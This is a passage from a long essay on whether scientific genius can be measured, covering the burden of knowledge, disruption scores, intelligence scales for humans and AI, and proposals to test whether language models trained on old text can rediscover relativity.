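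The same trend appears in the ages at which Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work, which Jones and Weinberg (2011) calculated for 525 laureates in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*.

| Field | Mean age, work before 1905 | Mean age, work after 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 |

The recent figures are uncertain by about three years either way, but the rise in physics is far larger. Newton was 23 when he wrote his tract on fluxions, Darwin was 29 when he read Malthus, and Einstein was 26 in 1905. Today, a physicist at any of these ages would usually still be in training or have just finished it.

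The best evidence that the burden can shrink also comes from physics. As quantum mechanics developed, the share of prize-winning work that physicists did by the age of 40 rose to a peak of 78 per cent in 1934, then fell to 19 per cent by 2000. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, and two years later he produced the first full version of quantum mechanics. Jones and Weinberg suggest that the new theory had made some of the old knowledge less necessary. The pattern appears among both theorists and experimenters, so it cannot be explained entirely by the fact that physics had more theorists in those years, although theorists generally do their best work earlier. If Jones and Weinberg are right, the burden is greatest when a field has gone a long time without a revolution.

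Newton reached the frontier of mathematics in about two years. A physicist who hopes to replace general relativity has to master it first, along with quantum field theory and several decades of failed attempts to combine the two. Newton had less to learn, but he had to invent more himself. The two feats are hard to rank because they call for different amounts of memory, patience and originality.

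### More researchers for the same progress

The problems themselves may also be getting harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this with a simple ratio:

research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

For about half a century, engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, or about 35 per cent growth a year. By 2014, keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by a factor of nearly 1.8, so research productivity is about 41 times lower (23 × 1.8). The number of researchers here is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, not a headcount.

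These figures depend on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that each raises output by a fixed percentage. The first commercial microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, so doubling that number meant adding 2,300 more. Doubling the number on a chip with 2.3 billion transistors means adding a million times as many, but under this definition it counts as the same amount of progress. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

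A slowdown in growth can have causes other than a shortage of ideas. The essay *Against the Burden of Knowledge* compares research to a car that needs more and more fuel, which may be because it is climbing a hill or because its engine is wearing out. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts patents instead of inferring ideas from growth, and finds that American firms now get more patents from a given amount of research than they used to. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by about 50 per cent since 1977, and firms produce three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar. A breakthrough patent here is one whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Firms may just have become keener to patent, so these findings don't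 settle the matter, but they weaken the inference from slow growth to a shortage of ideas.

Both sides are counting ordinary innovations, and no comparable data series exists for landmark discoveries like Darwin's theory. But the evidence on patents and chips shows that the effort behind results that look equal can change by a factor of 18 within one working lifetime, so we should not assume that the effort behind a great theory has stayed the same for 350 years.

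### Team size and the disruption score

Researchers have tried to measure something closer to a revolution, which is whether a paper makes earlier work unnecessary. They use the CD index:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score is (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. If 6 later papers cite only the paper, 2 cite both and 12 cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2. A score of 1 means that later papers cite the paper and none of them cite its references.

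In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied the disruption index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas, and the score fell with each additional member. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams. This complicates judging ability from results, because it implies that the same scientist looks more or less original depending on team size. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli re-analysed the link with team size in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025) and reported discrepancies.

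Four years later Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that the average score across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents had fallen steeply since the mid-twentieth century. Vincent Holst, a doctoral student in Brussels, then found a flaw in the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so the paper scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues counted 972,161 papers with a score of 1 in the original data. They used an open database to check 100 papers that scored 1 and supposedly had no references, and found that 93 did have references. Such errors are more common in older records, which makes the early decades look more disruptive than they were. When they removed the papers that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared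 for papers and shrank for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research and that the sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides. They dropped every item without references from the critics' data and still found that the average paper's disruptiveness had fallen by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also objected that some great papers really do cite nothing. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity is one, so a rule that excludes papers without references would exclude it.

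*Nature* published both sides in August 2026. By then the title of the critics' paper stated only that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, according to their university (VUB, 2026). The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes a further problem, citation inflation. Scientists now publish more papers and cite more, so a later paper is more likely to cite something on any given paper's reference list. This raises B or R and lowers the score even if the science has not changed.

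*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote this inventory, so it is not an independent assessment. But some of the studies use the wording of patents or the features of cars and phones instead of citations, and bad reference lists can't easily explain their results. The decline is probably real but smaller than the original paper reported. One study in the inventory found that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. On those figures, breakthroughs are no rarer than before, but far more scientists are competing to make them.

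### Simonton's extinction thesis

In 2013 Simonton argued in *Nature* that Einstein's kind of genius may have died out in the natural sciences. He says a scientific genius must have ideas that are original, useful and surprising, so extending what experts already know isn't enough. In the past, such people founded new disciplines, as Galileo did with telescopic astronomy, or overturned old ones, as Darwin did. Simonton thinks scientists can no longer do either. He says that for more than a century new disciplines, such as biochemistry, have been hybrids of existing ones. He also says that the existing disciplines have only loose ends, without the stubborn anomalies that Kuhn thought must pile up before a revolution. He thinks theoretical physics may be an exception, because physicists can't yet unify gravity with the other forces.

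Simonton does not think scientists have become less clever. He suspects that a first-rate researcher now needs more raw intelligence than a genius did in Newton's time, because there is much more to master. In another version of the essay, *Is Scientific Genius Obsolete?* (2016), he writes that, to change his mind, a physicist would have to unify all four forces with few assumptions, make surprising predictions that experimenters can test, and force a rewriting of introductory textbooks.

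Scientific American's *Is the age of scientific genius over?* separates the question of whether geniuses still exist from whether they can still make discoveries of the old kind. If only the second has changed, we can't judge the ability of living physicists by the lack of a new Einstein. A Big Think column explains how such discoveries could become out of reach even with plenty of problems left. A new theory has to match every success of the old one, explain something the old one could not, and make a new prediction that observers can check. The list of successes to match gets longer every year. A revolution is still possible, according to the column.

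Simonton's claim that the age of genius is over is little more than a guess, because scientists evidently can't tell in advance which unsolved problems will lead to a revolution. In 1894, eleven years before Einstein's papers, Michelson said that most of the great underlying principles of physics had probably been established. Mercury's orbit also looked like a minor problem until general relativity explained it. The more modest claim that it is now much harder for one person working alone to make a revolutionary discovery fits the evidence on ages and teams.

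### The collective brain

In "Innovation in the Collective Brain" (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich question whether great discoveries ever depended mainly on single minds. They argue that a society works like a brain whose cells are people. New ideas come from luck, small improvements and combining existing ideas, as Newton did with Descartes's equations for curves and Wallis's method for finding areas. The rate of innovation depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they learn from one another and how much they differ.

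Henrich illustrates the argument in his book *The Secret of Our Success* with two imaginary populations. Let *a* be the chance that a person works out an invention alone, and *n* the number of friends they can learn from. Each friend who has the invention passes it on half the time. The share *q* of people who end up with it then settles at

*q* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × [1 − (1 − *q*/2)ⁿ]

People in the first population are clever but have only one friend each (*a* = 0.1, *n* = 1), and *q* is 18 per cent. People in the second are a hundred times less inventive but have ten friends each (*a* = 0.001, *n* = 10), and *q* is 99.9 per cent. Someone who judged intelligence by counting inventions would wrongly conclude that the second population is cleverer.

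Evidence from real societies is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies and found that larger ones had more kinds of fishing tools. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But ten islands are a small sample, and studies of hunter-gatherers have often found that the environment predicts the number of tools better than population does.

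Individual ability still matters a great deal in Henrich's model. If *a* is zero, nobody ever has the invention, however many friends they have. The equation describes how far an invention spreads, whereas a landmark discovery depends on who makes it first. If the two populations are the same size, the clever one will produce a first inventor about a hundred times as often. The collective brain also can't explain differences between people who shared it. Other students in Cambridge in 1664 could have read Descartes and Wallis, but only Newton went on to invent the calculus. The account is much better at explaining why nobody invented it in 1364 and why several people were close to it by 1670.

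### What a discovery measures

A discovery depends on the knowledge and open problems of its time as well as on the discoverer's ability. A competent mathematics student of today, sent back to 1664, could write out the calculus in a few days without having anything like Newton's ability. If Newton were brought to the present at 21, he would need years of study before he could attempt anything new, and he might then choose a problem that nobody can solve yet.

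Comparisons of ability are safest between people who worked on the same problem with the same resources. We can compare Newton with Gregory and Leibniz, or Einstein with Poincaré and Lorentz, far more confidently than Newton with Einstein. For machines, this favours Hassabis's 1911 proposal, which gives the model roughly the same problem and resources as Einstein. In Altman's example of quantum gravity, the machine would start with another century of mathematics and measurements, and could draw on more text than any physicist could read in a lifetime. If it succeeded where physicists had failed, it might have greater ability, or it might have succeeded because one system had learned what people have to divide among many specialists.

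## How far Einstein stands above an ordinary person

Einstein also marks a point on a scale of minds that runs from animals through ordinary people to future machines. If he is only slightly above an ordinary person, a machine that reaches the ordinary level should match him soon afterwards, and a test based on his discoveries would add little to an easier one. If he is far above, machines might do ordinary mental work for decades without discovering anything like relativity.

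### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the gap between Einstein and an ordinary person is tiny compared with the range of possible minds. His essay *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with the everyday scale of intelligence, a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He replaces it with a much longer line on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left, the last two side by side. The rest of the line is for minds far more intelligent than any human's.

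Yudkowsky's reason is that the two men have nearly the same brain. Each has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, he says, and Einstein has at most some minor genetic improvements. Chimpanzees have all three parts too, so the list is a poor illustration, but two human brains are more alike than either is like a chimpanzee's. When Yudkowsky showed his diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky thought Hofstadter had failed to imagine minds greater than Einstein's. But minds far greater than Einstein's could be possible even if the gap below him is wide, so Hofstadter may have been right about the gap.

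The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same scale to predict how fast AI will improve. In the talk quoted in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, he expects AI to need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of the village idiot. Then, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", a leading theoretical physicist. Katja Grace (2015) explains the reasoning in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. If the slowest and sharpest people have almost identical brains, the range of human intelligence must be narrow, and AI will probably cross it "in a blink". She calls this argument "superficially plausible".

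In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis agrees that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a man and a mouse, but he denies that machines must therefore cross the smaller gap quickly. Scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares, because they have so few Einsteins to study. A small difference between two brains could thus be very hard to engineer.

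Davis also doubts that engineers could turn an ordinary mind into a superior one just by running it faster, because a machine a tenth as fast as another can still do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long. That is true, but the extra time matters. A physicist who worked exactly as Einstein did, at a tenth of the speed, would have needed eighty years to get from the equivalence principle of 1907 to the field equations of 1915.

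### Why IQ gives no distances

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (Alexander, 2016) extends IQ into a scale on which rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, the village idiot 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Alexander stresses that IQ does not actually work this way.

IQ is a rank, so it doesn't work this way. Suppose five people solve 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 puzzles in an hour, and another five solve 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. A score based on rank would be the same for the best person in each group. But the best person solved 4 more puzzles than the worst in the first group, and 150 more in the second. Similarly, an IQ of 160 means that only about one person in 30,000 scores higher. It doesn't measure how much more someone with that score can do than someone with an IQ of 100.

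The size of the population also limits how high an IQ can be. The top rank among 8 billion people corresponds to an IQ of about 195, so a score of 200 matches no possible rank among people now alive. A chimpanzee has no IQ because it does not belong to the population that the test ranks.

A physical measure can include other species, but it may still not show which gap between species is larger. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Alexander, 2017) discusses the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. A chimpanzee's score is 5 times a mouse's, while a human's is only 3 times a chimpanzee's, so the gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger by ratio. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger by subtraction, at 5 points against 2. The data give no reason to prefer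 one method over the other.

Raw brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in one sample of 46 men, while a chimpanzee's is 275 to 500. The largest and smallest of these men therefore differed by nearly as much as the smallest man and a large-brained chimpanzee. Alexander treats brain size as a very weak guide to intelligence. Einstein's brain supports this view, since it weighed 1,230 grams, somewhat less than average for a man.

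The scale also rests on the assumption that all minds can be ranked on one line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that predictions of an "intelligence explosion" depend on this assumption, because intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it is a single quantity. Davis raises a similar objection against Bostrom and adds that we have no useful measure, or even definition, of intelligence across animals.

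### How long machines took to cross the human range

Engineering time is the most relevant measure for Bostrom's prediction. AI Impacts, a research group Grace co-founded, has estimated for several tasks how long machines took to improve from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players or experts.

Chess has the best data because its Elo ratings put people and programs on one scale. A player rated 400 points above another should score ten times as many points in games between them. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts a beginner at about 800 and a world champion at about 2,800. That gap is five steps of 400, which implies a score ratio of 10⁵, or 100,000 to 1. Programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1,300 to 2,800, an average of about 38 points a year.

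Go programs took at least thirty years to get from beginner level to superhuman play. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. She dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, and a later version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten him. The last part of the crossing was fast, as programs went from never having beaten a professional in an even game to beating the champion Lee Sedol in about six months. That made the whole crossing look much faster at first, and Alexander had once used it as evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

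AI Impacts (2020) found similarly slow progress in draughts and the video game StarCraft. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes the exception, image classification.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of 1,300 to world champion | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
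| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Image classification | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

In the image task, a person or program has five guesses at what a picture shows. Five untrained people had a median error rate of 19 per cent, and the better of two trained people had an error rate of 5.1 per cent. The best program's error rate was 15.3 per cent in 2012 and 4.5 per cent in 2015. Seven people are too few to establish either end of the human range, and hardly anyone practises this task the way people practise chess. The true range may therefore be wider, and programs may need more than three years to cross it.

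Yudkowsky's scale compares the human range with the distance below it, so the time machines took to reach beginner level also matters. For images, they took at least 14 years, much longer than they took to cross the human range, which fits his scale. For Go, they took less than 19 years from the first program in 1968, much less time than they took to cross the human range. Computing power and research budgets grew over these periods, so a year of work in 1970 isn't equivalent to a year in 2015. These figures don't establish how wide the human range is in general, but they do show that it can be wide for a demanding mental skill.

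AI Impacts explains how people with nearly identical brains can differ so much. Every generation inherits new harmful mutations, some of which make brains work less well. Removing a random part from a machine can make it much worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Good and bad runners also have bodies of nearly the same design, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

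Alexander found this explanation incomplete and considered others. One was that a machine can seem to stay at human level for years because its abilities are uneven. Self-driving cars in 2017 had faster reflexes than any human driver but coped badly with ice or animals on the road, and their average ability fell within the human range. He also considered that Yudkowsky's picture may be wrong, and that Einstein may really be as far above an average person as an average person is above a mouse. He found that shocking but could not rule it out.

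Language models are a better test of Bostrom's prediction than chess programs because they work across many subjects. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot's apparent level to Einstein's. He added that the time was still less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that models had arguably reached the lower level only in 2024. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, far above what an ordinary person could do. Progress in mathematics has therefore been much faster than in board games, though it still took years rather than moments.

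### How much evidence Einstein needed

In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky makes a separate claim about how Einstein reached general relativity, and defends a remark attributed to him. Asked what he would have said if the starlight measurements of 1919 had contradicted his theory, Einstein reportedly answered, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord", because the theory was correct.

Yudkowsky's defence depends on measuring evidence in bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. Suppose a million theories are equally likely at first, and one of them is right. The odds on the right one start at 1 to 999,999, and *n* bits of evidence for it multiply them by 2ⁿ.

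| Evidence | Odds on the right theory | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 999,999 | 0.1 per cent |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 to 999,999 | 51 per cent |
| 27 bits | 134,217,728 to 999,999 | 99.3 per cent |

It therefore takes about 20 bits to single out one theory among a million, and only 7 more to be nearly certain of it. With 100 million theories, Yudkowsky's own example, it takes 27 bits to single one out and a total of about 34 to be nearly certain. He argues that Einstein could not have written down the right equations without enough evidence to pick them out, and that it would be a strange coincidence if Einstein had exactly that much. So Einstein probably had enough to be sure of the theory before anyone measured the starlight.

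This argument leaves out luck. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on the essay that most theorists who think they are right are wrong, and that Einstein could have been "a lucky draw from the same process". Suppose 1,000 theorists each have only 10 bits of evidence, which leaves each with about 1,000 theories to choose from, and each picks one at random. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one picks the right theory (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). That theorist would become famous but would have had no good reason to feel certain.

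*Einstein's Speed* (Yudkowsky, 2008) replies that chance alone can't explain Einstein's success because he succeeded several times. His run of successes in 1905 supports this, since it was very unlikely to happen by chance. It doesn't show that his certainty about general relativity was justified, because he had also defended the incorrect 1913 equations for about two years. Another reader pointed out that his timing was lucky too, because the early expeditions to measure the bending of starlight failed while his prediction was still half the correct value.

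*Einstein's Speed* also explains how Einstein managed with so little new data. He worked out what the known laws of physics had in common and asked what a law of gravity with the same character would be like. Each of those known laws summarised a great many experiments, so he was indirectly using a large body of evidence. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein was still guided by data and used it more effectively than others did.

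The essay originally went further and said that Einstein made no mistakes that required more experimental evidence to correct. A reader replied that Einstein gave up his 1913 equations partly because they failed to account for Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Einstein did need an observation, though an old one, to help him correct his theory.

Yudkowsky guesses that one person in a million has enough general intelligence to be a potential Einstein, which would have meant more than six thousand of them in 2008. The guess has no data behind it, but it fits the evidence that very few people of extremely high ability make a landmark discovery. In *Einstein's Superpowers* he criticises the habit of talking about Einstein and Newton as if they had magical gifts.

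### General relativity from three frames

Yudkowsky also thinks that Einstein used evidence very badly compared with what is possible. His story *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines a world in which the average IQ is 140 on our scale. The stars begin to flicker in a code that turns out to be a picture of 32 × 512 × 256 bits (4,194,304). A second picture arrives ten years later, and by the third, people have worked out much of the physics of the universe that the pictures come from.

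He concludes that a "Bayesian superintelligence", a mind that reasons almost perfectly with probabilities, would think of general relativity as a possible explanation by the third webcam frame of a falling apple, though it might not rank the theory first. The third frame matters because two frames can show the apple's speed, but it takes a third to show whether that speed is changing.

In theory, such a mind could learn a great deal from little data. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, and 20 bits can single out one theory among a million. A picture with four million bits could in principle distinguish among vastly more theories. But Yudkowsky notes that repeated information doesn't count, and that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The dispute is therefore over how many of the bits in a video of an apple are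 relevant to general relativity.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, argues that a few video frames of a falling apple provide almost no evidence for Newton's theory of gravity or Einstein's. The frames might show that the apple is solid and accelerates downwards at a constant rate, but many theories predict this: the camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground could pull on everything equally, or objects could simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's theory requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. Two apples falling side by side even look like evidence against it, because they don't visibly move towards each other.

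The frames also can't show how gravity changes with distance. The Earth's centre is about 6.4 million metres below the apple. During a fall of one metre, an inverse-square force grows by about 3 parts in 10 million, and an inverse-cube force by about 5 parts in 10 million. The difference is too small to measure with any webcam. General relativity is even harder to detect because its corrections to Newton's law at the Earth's surface are on the order of one part in a billion.

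Perfect reasoning does not remove this difficulty. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that covers every theory a computer could run and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves that probability. Suppose general relativity takes 20 bits more than the rule "everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate". It starts out about a million times less likely than the rule, and it stays that way as long as both predict the same frames. To make up the difference, the mind needs 20 bits of evidence from observations on which the two theories disagree, and another thousand frames of the apple would supply almost none.

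A defender can reply that a picture contains more than an apple's path. Yudkowsky suggests that the mind might even guess general relativity from one frame that shows a bent blade of grass. In principle, the laws of physics affect everything about how the grass looks. But titotal answers that the grass's shape also depends on its density, mass and cell structure, which the camera doesn't record. These unknowns would hide any trace of relativity. The apple and grass that titotal shows readers are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

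Whether Yudkowsky's claim is right depends partly on what "consider" means. Read loosely, the claim is true but trivial, because Solomonoff induction considers every computable theory from the start. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the mind would think general relativity reasonably likely, and titotal's objection to that version succeeds.

Scientists resolve such ambiguities with experiments that isolate one cause. In 1798, Cavendish measured the pull between lead balls with a delicate hanging balance, enclosed to keep out draughts. Watching apples more carefully could not have provided the same information. titotal accepts that an AI given the results of people's experiments could deduce the laws of physics far faster than people did.

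## Testing whether machines can rediscover past theories

Nobody can build Yudkowsky's perfect reasoner, but researchers can give real machines the evidence that past scientists had and see what theories they produce. Computer scientists did this decades before the first large language models.

### Programs that find laws in numbers

In the late 1970s Pat Langley wrote a program called BACON, which he later developed further with the AI pioneer Herbert Simon. It used a few simple rules to search tables of measurements for a combination that stays constant. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried their product. For example, the program could be given each planet's distance from the Sun, D, in units of the Earth's distance, and the time the planet takes to go round, P, in years.

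| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Across the planets, distance from the sun (D) and orbital period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states.

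Kepler published his first book on the planets in 1596 and found this law more than twenty years later. He spent little of that time on the arithmetic in the table. He first tried to fit the five regular solids between the planets' spheres, and he had to work out for himself which quantities to compare. Langley and Simon gave BACON the right variables, which left a much smaller problem.

Later programs needed less help. According to BBC Science Focus, one at Cornell University in 2009 found Newton's second law in data from a swinging pendulum, and one at MIT in 2018 worked out the laws of several simulated worlds from the path of a bouncing ball. The magazine suggests that an AI could find E = mc² in the same way, if someone built a simulated world in which an object's mass appears to increase with its speed. But whoever built that world would have to put special relativity into it. Einstein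 derived the equation from his own theory, without any such observation. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *From Kepler to Newton* that the designers of earlier "AI physicist" programs usually "bake in" the physics.

Yin (2024), in *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist*, proposed seven harder tests for machines that have read no human text about the discoveries. In one, the machine can look up the position of any visible object in the sky at any moment, and must find Kepler's laws and conclude that the planets go round the Sun. In another, it must derive the equation for a vibrating string without knowing calculus. Yin compares these tasks to beating a top Go player of a thousand years ago, which is easier than beating today's champion.

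Of Yin's seven tests, the closest to Newton's physics requires a machine to discover the law of inertia and the law of falling bodies inside the video game Minecraft. Minecraft is an odd choice for this. Yin's sample program puts a stone block in mid-air and checks its position a second later, but stone blocks in Minecraft don't fall. None of the tests comes from biology, because Yin wanted problems that a machine can solve from a self-contained dataset or simulation. Darwin's theory doesn't fit that requirement well, since his evidence came from breeders, barnacles, fossils and the distribution of species across the world.

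### Hassabis's proposal and the Einstein Test

A language model can be trained on the books and papers that past scientists read, which makes a more ambitious test possible. In the best-known version, proposed by Hassabis, the training data stops at 1911 and the model has to come up with general relativity. He has also described a version with a 1901 cutoff, in which the target is Einstein's work of 1905. The earlier cutoff gives the model fewer hints. Einstein had already published the equivalence principle by 1911, while a model with a 1901 cutoff would not even have Poincaré's *Science and Hypothesis*, which Einstein read with his friends in Bern. Success in either version would challenge Zahavy's claim that language models lack a mechanism for abduction, the step from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it.

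Hassabis did not specify a procedure. In May 2026, David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld proposed a five-stage procedure, which they called the Einstein Test.

1. The developers give a testing team the design of their system and the details of its training.
2. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough that the system has not seen and collects everything scientists knew before it. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test. The testers check that it had no other source of knowledge.
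3. The testers tell the system which unsolved problems the scientists of the time faced.
4. A team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. If the system asks for an experimental result, the team supplies it, provided that scientists of the period had it or could have obtained it. Otherwise the system may design a different experiment, and the team must arrange for someone to carry it out.
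5. The system continues until it announces a solution or gives up. It passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The fourth stage improves on simple question and answer because nobody tells the machine which experiments matter, so it has to ask good questions. Wolf wanted to know whether a machine could do this. The five proposers did not set a time limit or say how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce. That number matters a great deal, because a single success would show only peak performance and might be luck.

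The third stage is harder to carry out than it looks. The proposers warn that the guidance must not point to facts whose importance became clear only afterwards. Yet their example for special relativity is to ask the system to explain time dilation (the slowing of moving clocks) or the behaviour of light. No physicist before 1905 was trying to explain slow clocks. Special relativity predicted time dilation, and experimenters first measured it in 1938, so a system given this hint would start with one of the theory's strangest results.

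The rules for passing also fit the history poorly. Poincaré's note of June 1905 had the same equations as Einstein's paper. If "formally equivalent" refers to the equations, Poincaré would pass, although he never adopted Einstein's view of time. Einstein himself would fail on general relativity, because the test ends when a system asserts that a wrong answer is right, as he did in 1913.

### Language models trained on old text

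Either version of Hassabis's test requires a historical language model, which is trained only on text from before a chosen date. Several groups have built such models. Developers measure a model's size in parameters, the values that training adjusts, and its training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

Of these models, Michael Hla's GPT-1900, with 3.29 billion parameters, is the most clearly designed for discovery. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the training data for the standard version of his base model includes some text from after 1900, so he made a stricter version. He then trained it on five passes through a collection of pre-1900 physics texts, to prepare it for instruction training and a final stage of trial-and-error training on discovery. It can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, which is much less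 than the length of Einstein's paper on special relativity. A sister model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1905, which cover Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. It also compares the three models with one another and with a small modern one, Qwen3-4B. The science questions in the table come from school examinations and are multiple-choice, mostly with four options. For the history questions, each model had to give the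 year of an event from before its cutoff and say something correct about it.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Cutoff | Hard school science questions right | Past events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 | 1900 | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 | 1913 | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 13 | 1930 | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 2025 | 51.6% | not tested |

Random guessing would get about 25 per cent of the science questions right, so GPT-1900 did no better than chance, and TypewriterLM did only slightly better. These models are far too weak to make a fair attempt at relativity, and none of the three has rediscovered a landmark theory.

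Talkie's makers want to see whether it can arrive at inventions from after its cutoff, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. They have published no attempt at these. The closest test they report is in programming, a good choice because nobody in 1930 had seen a computer program. They showed Talkie a few short Python programs and gave it 100 tries at each new problem. It solved some of them, but every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In its best result, Talkie was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the program that decodes it. It copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus, which was the right idea but a very small step.

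Much of the difficulty comes from a shortage of old text. Historians can find more in archives, but the supply is fixed, and most of it exists only on paper. Software that turns scanned pages into text makes many mistakes, especially with old type. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on versions people had typed out. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

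Very little of the text these models were trained on is physics. Books make up more than 99 per cent of TypewriterLM's collection. The Royal Society's scientific papers, which Luo and colleagues added separately, come to 70 million tokens, or 0.13 per cent. TypewriterLM's collection is also in English, and Talkie's is almost entirely in English. Einstein, Minkowski and Riemann wrote in German, while Poincaré, Ricci and Levi-Civita published their relevant work in French. A model trained only on English text would lack most of the papers that make a 1911 cutoff so convenient for testing whether a model can rediscover general relativity.

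### Contamination

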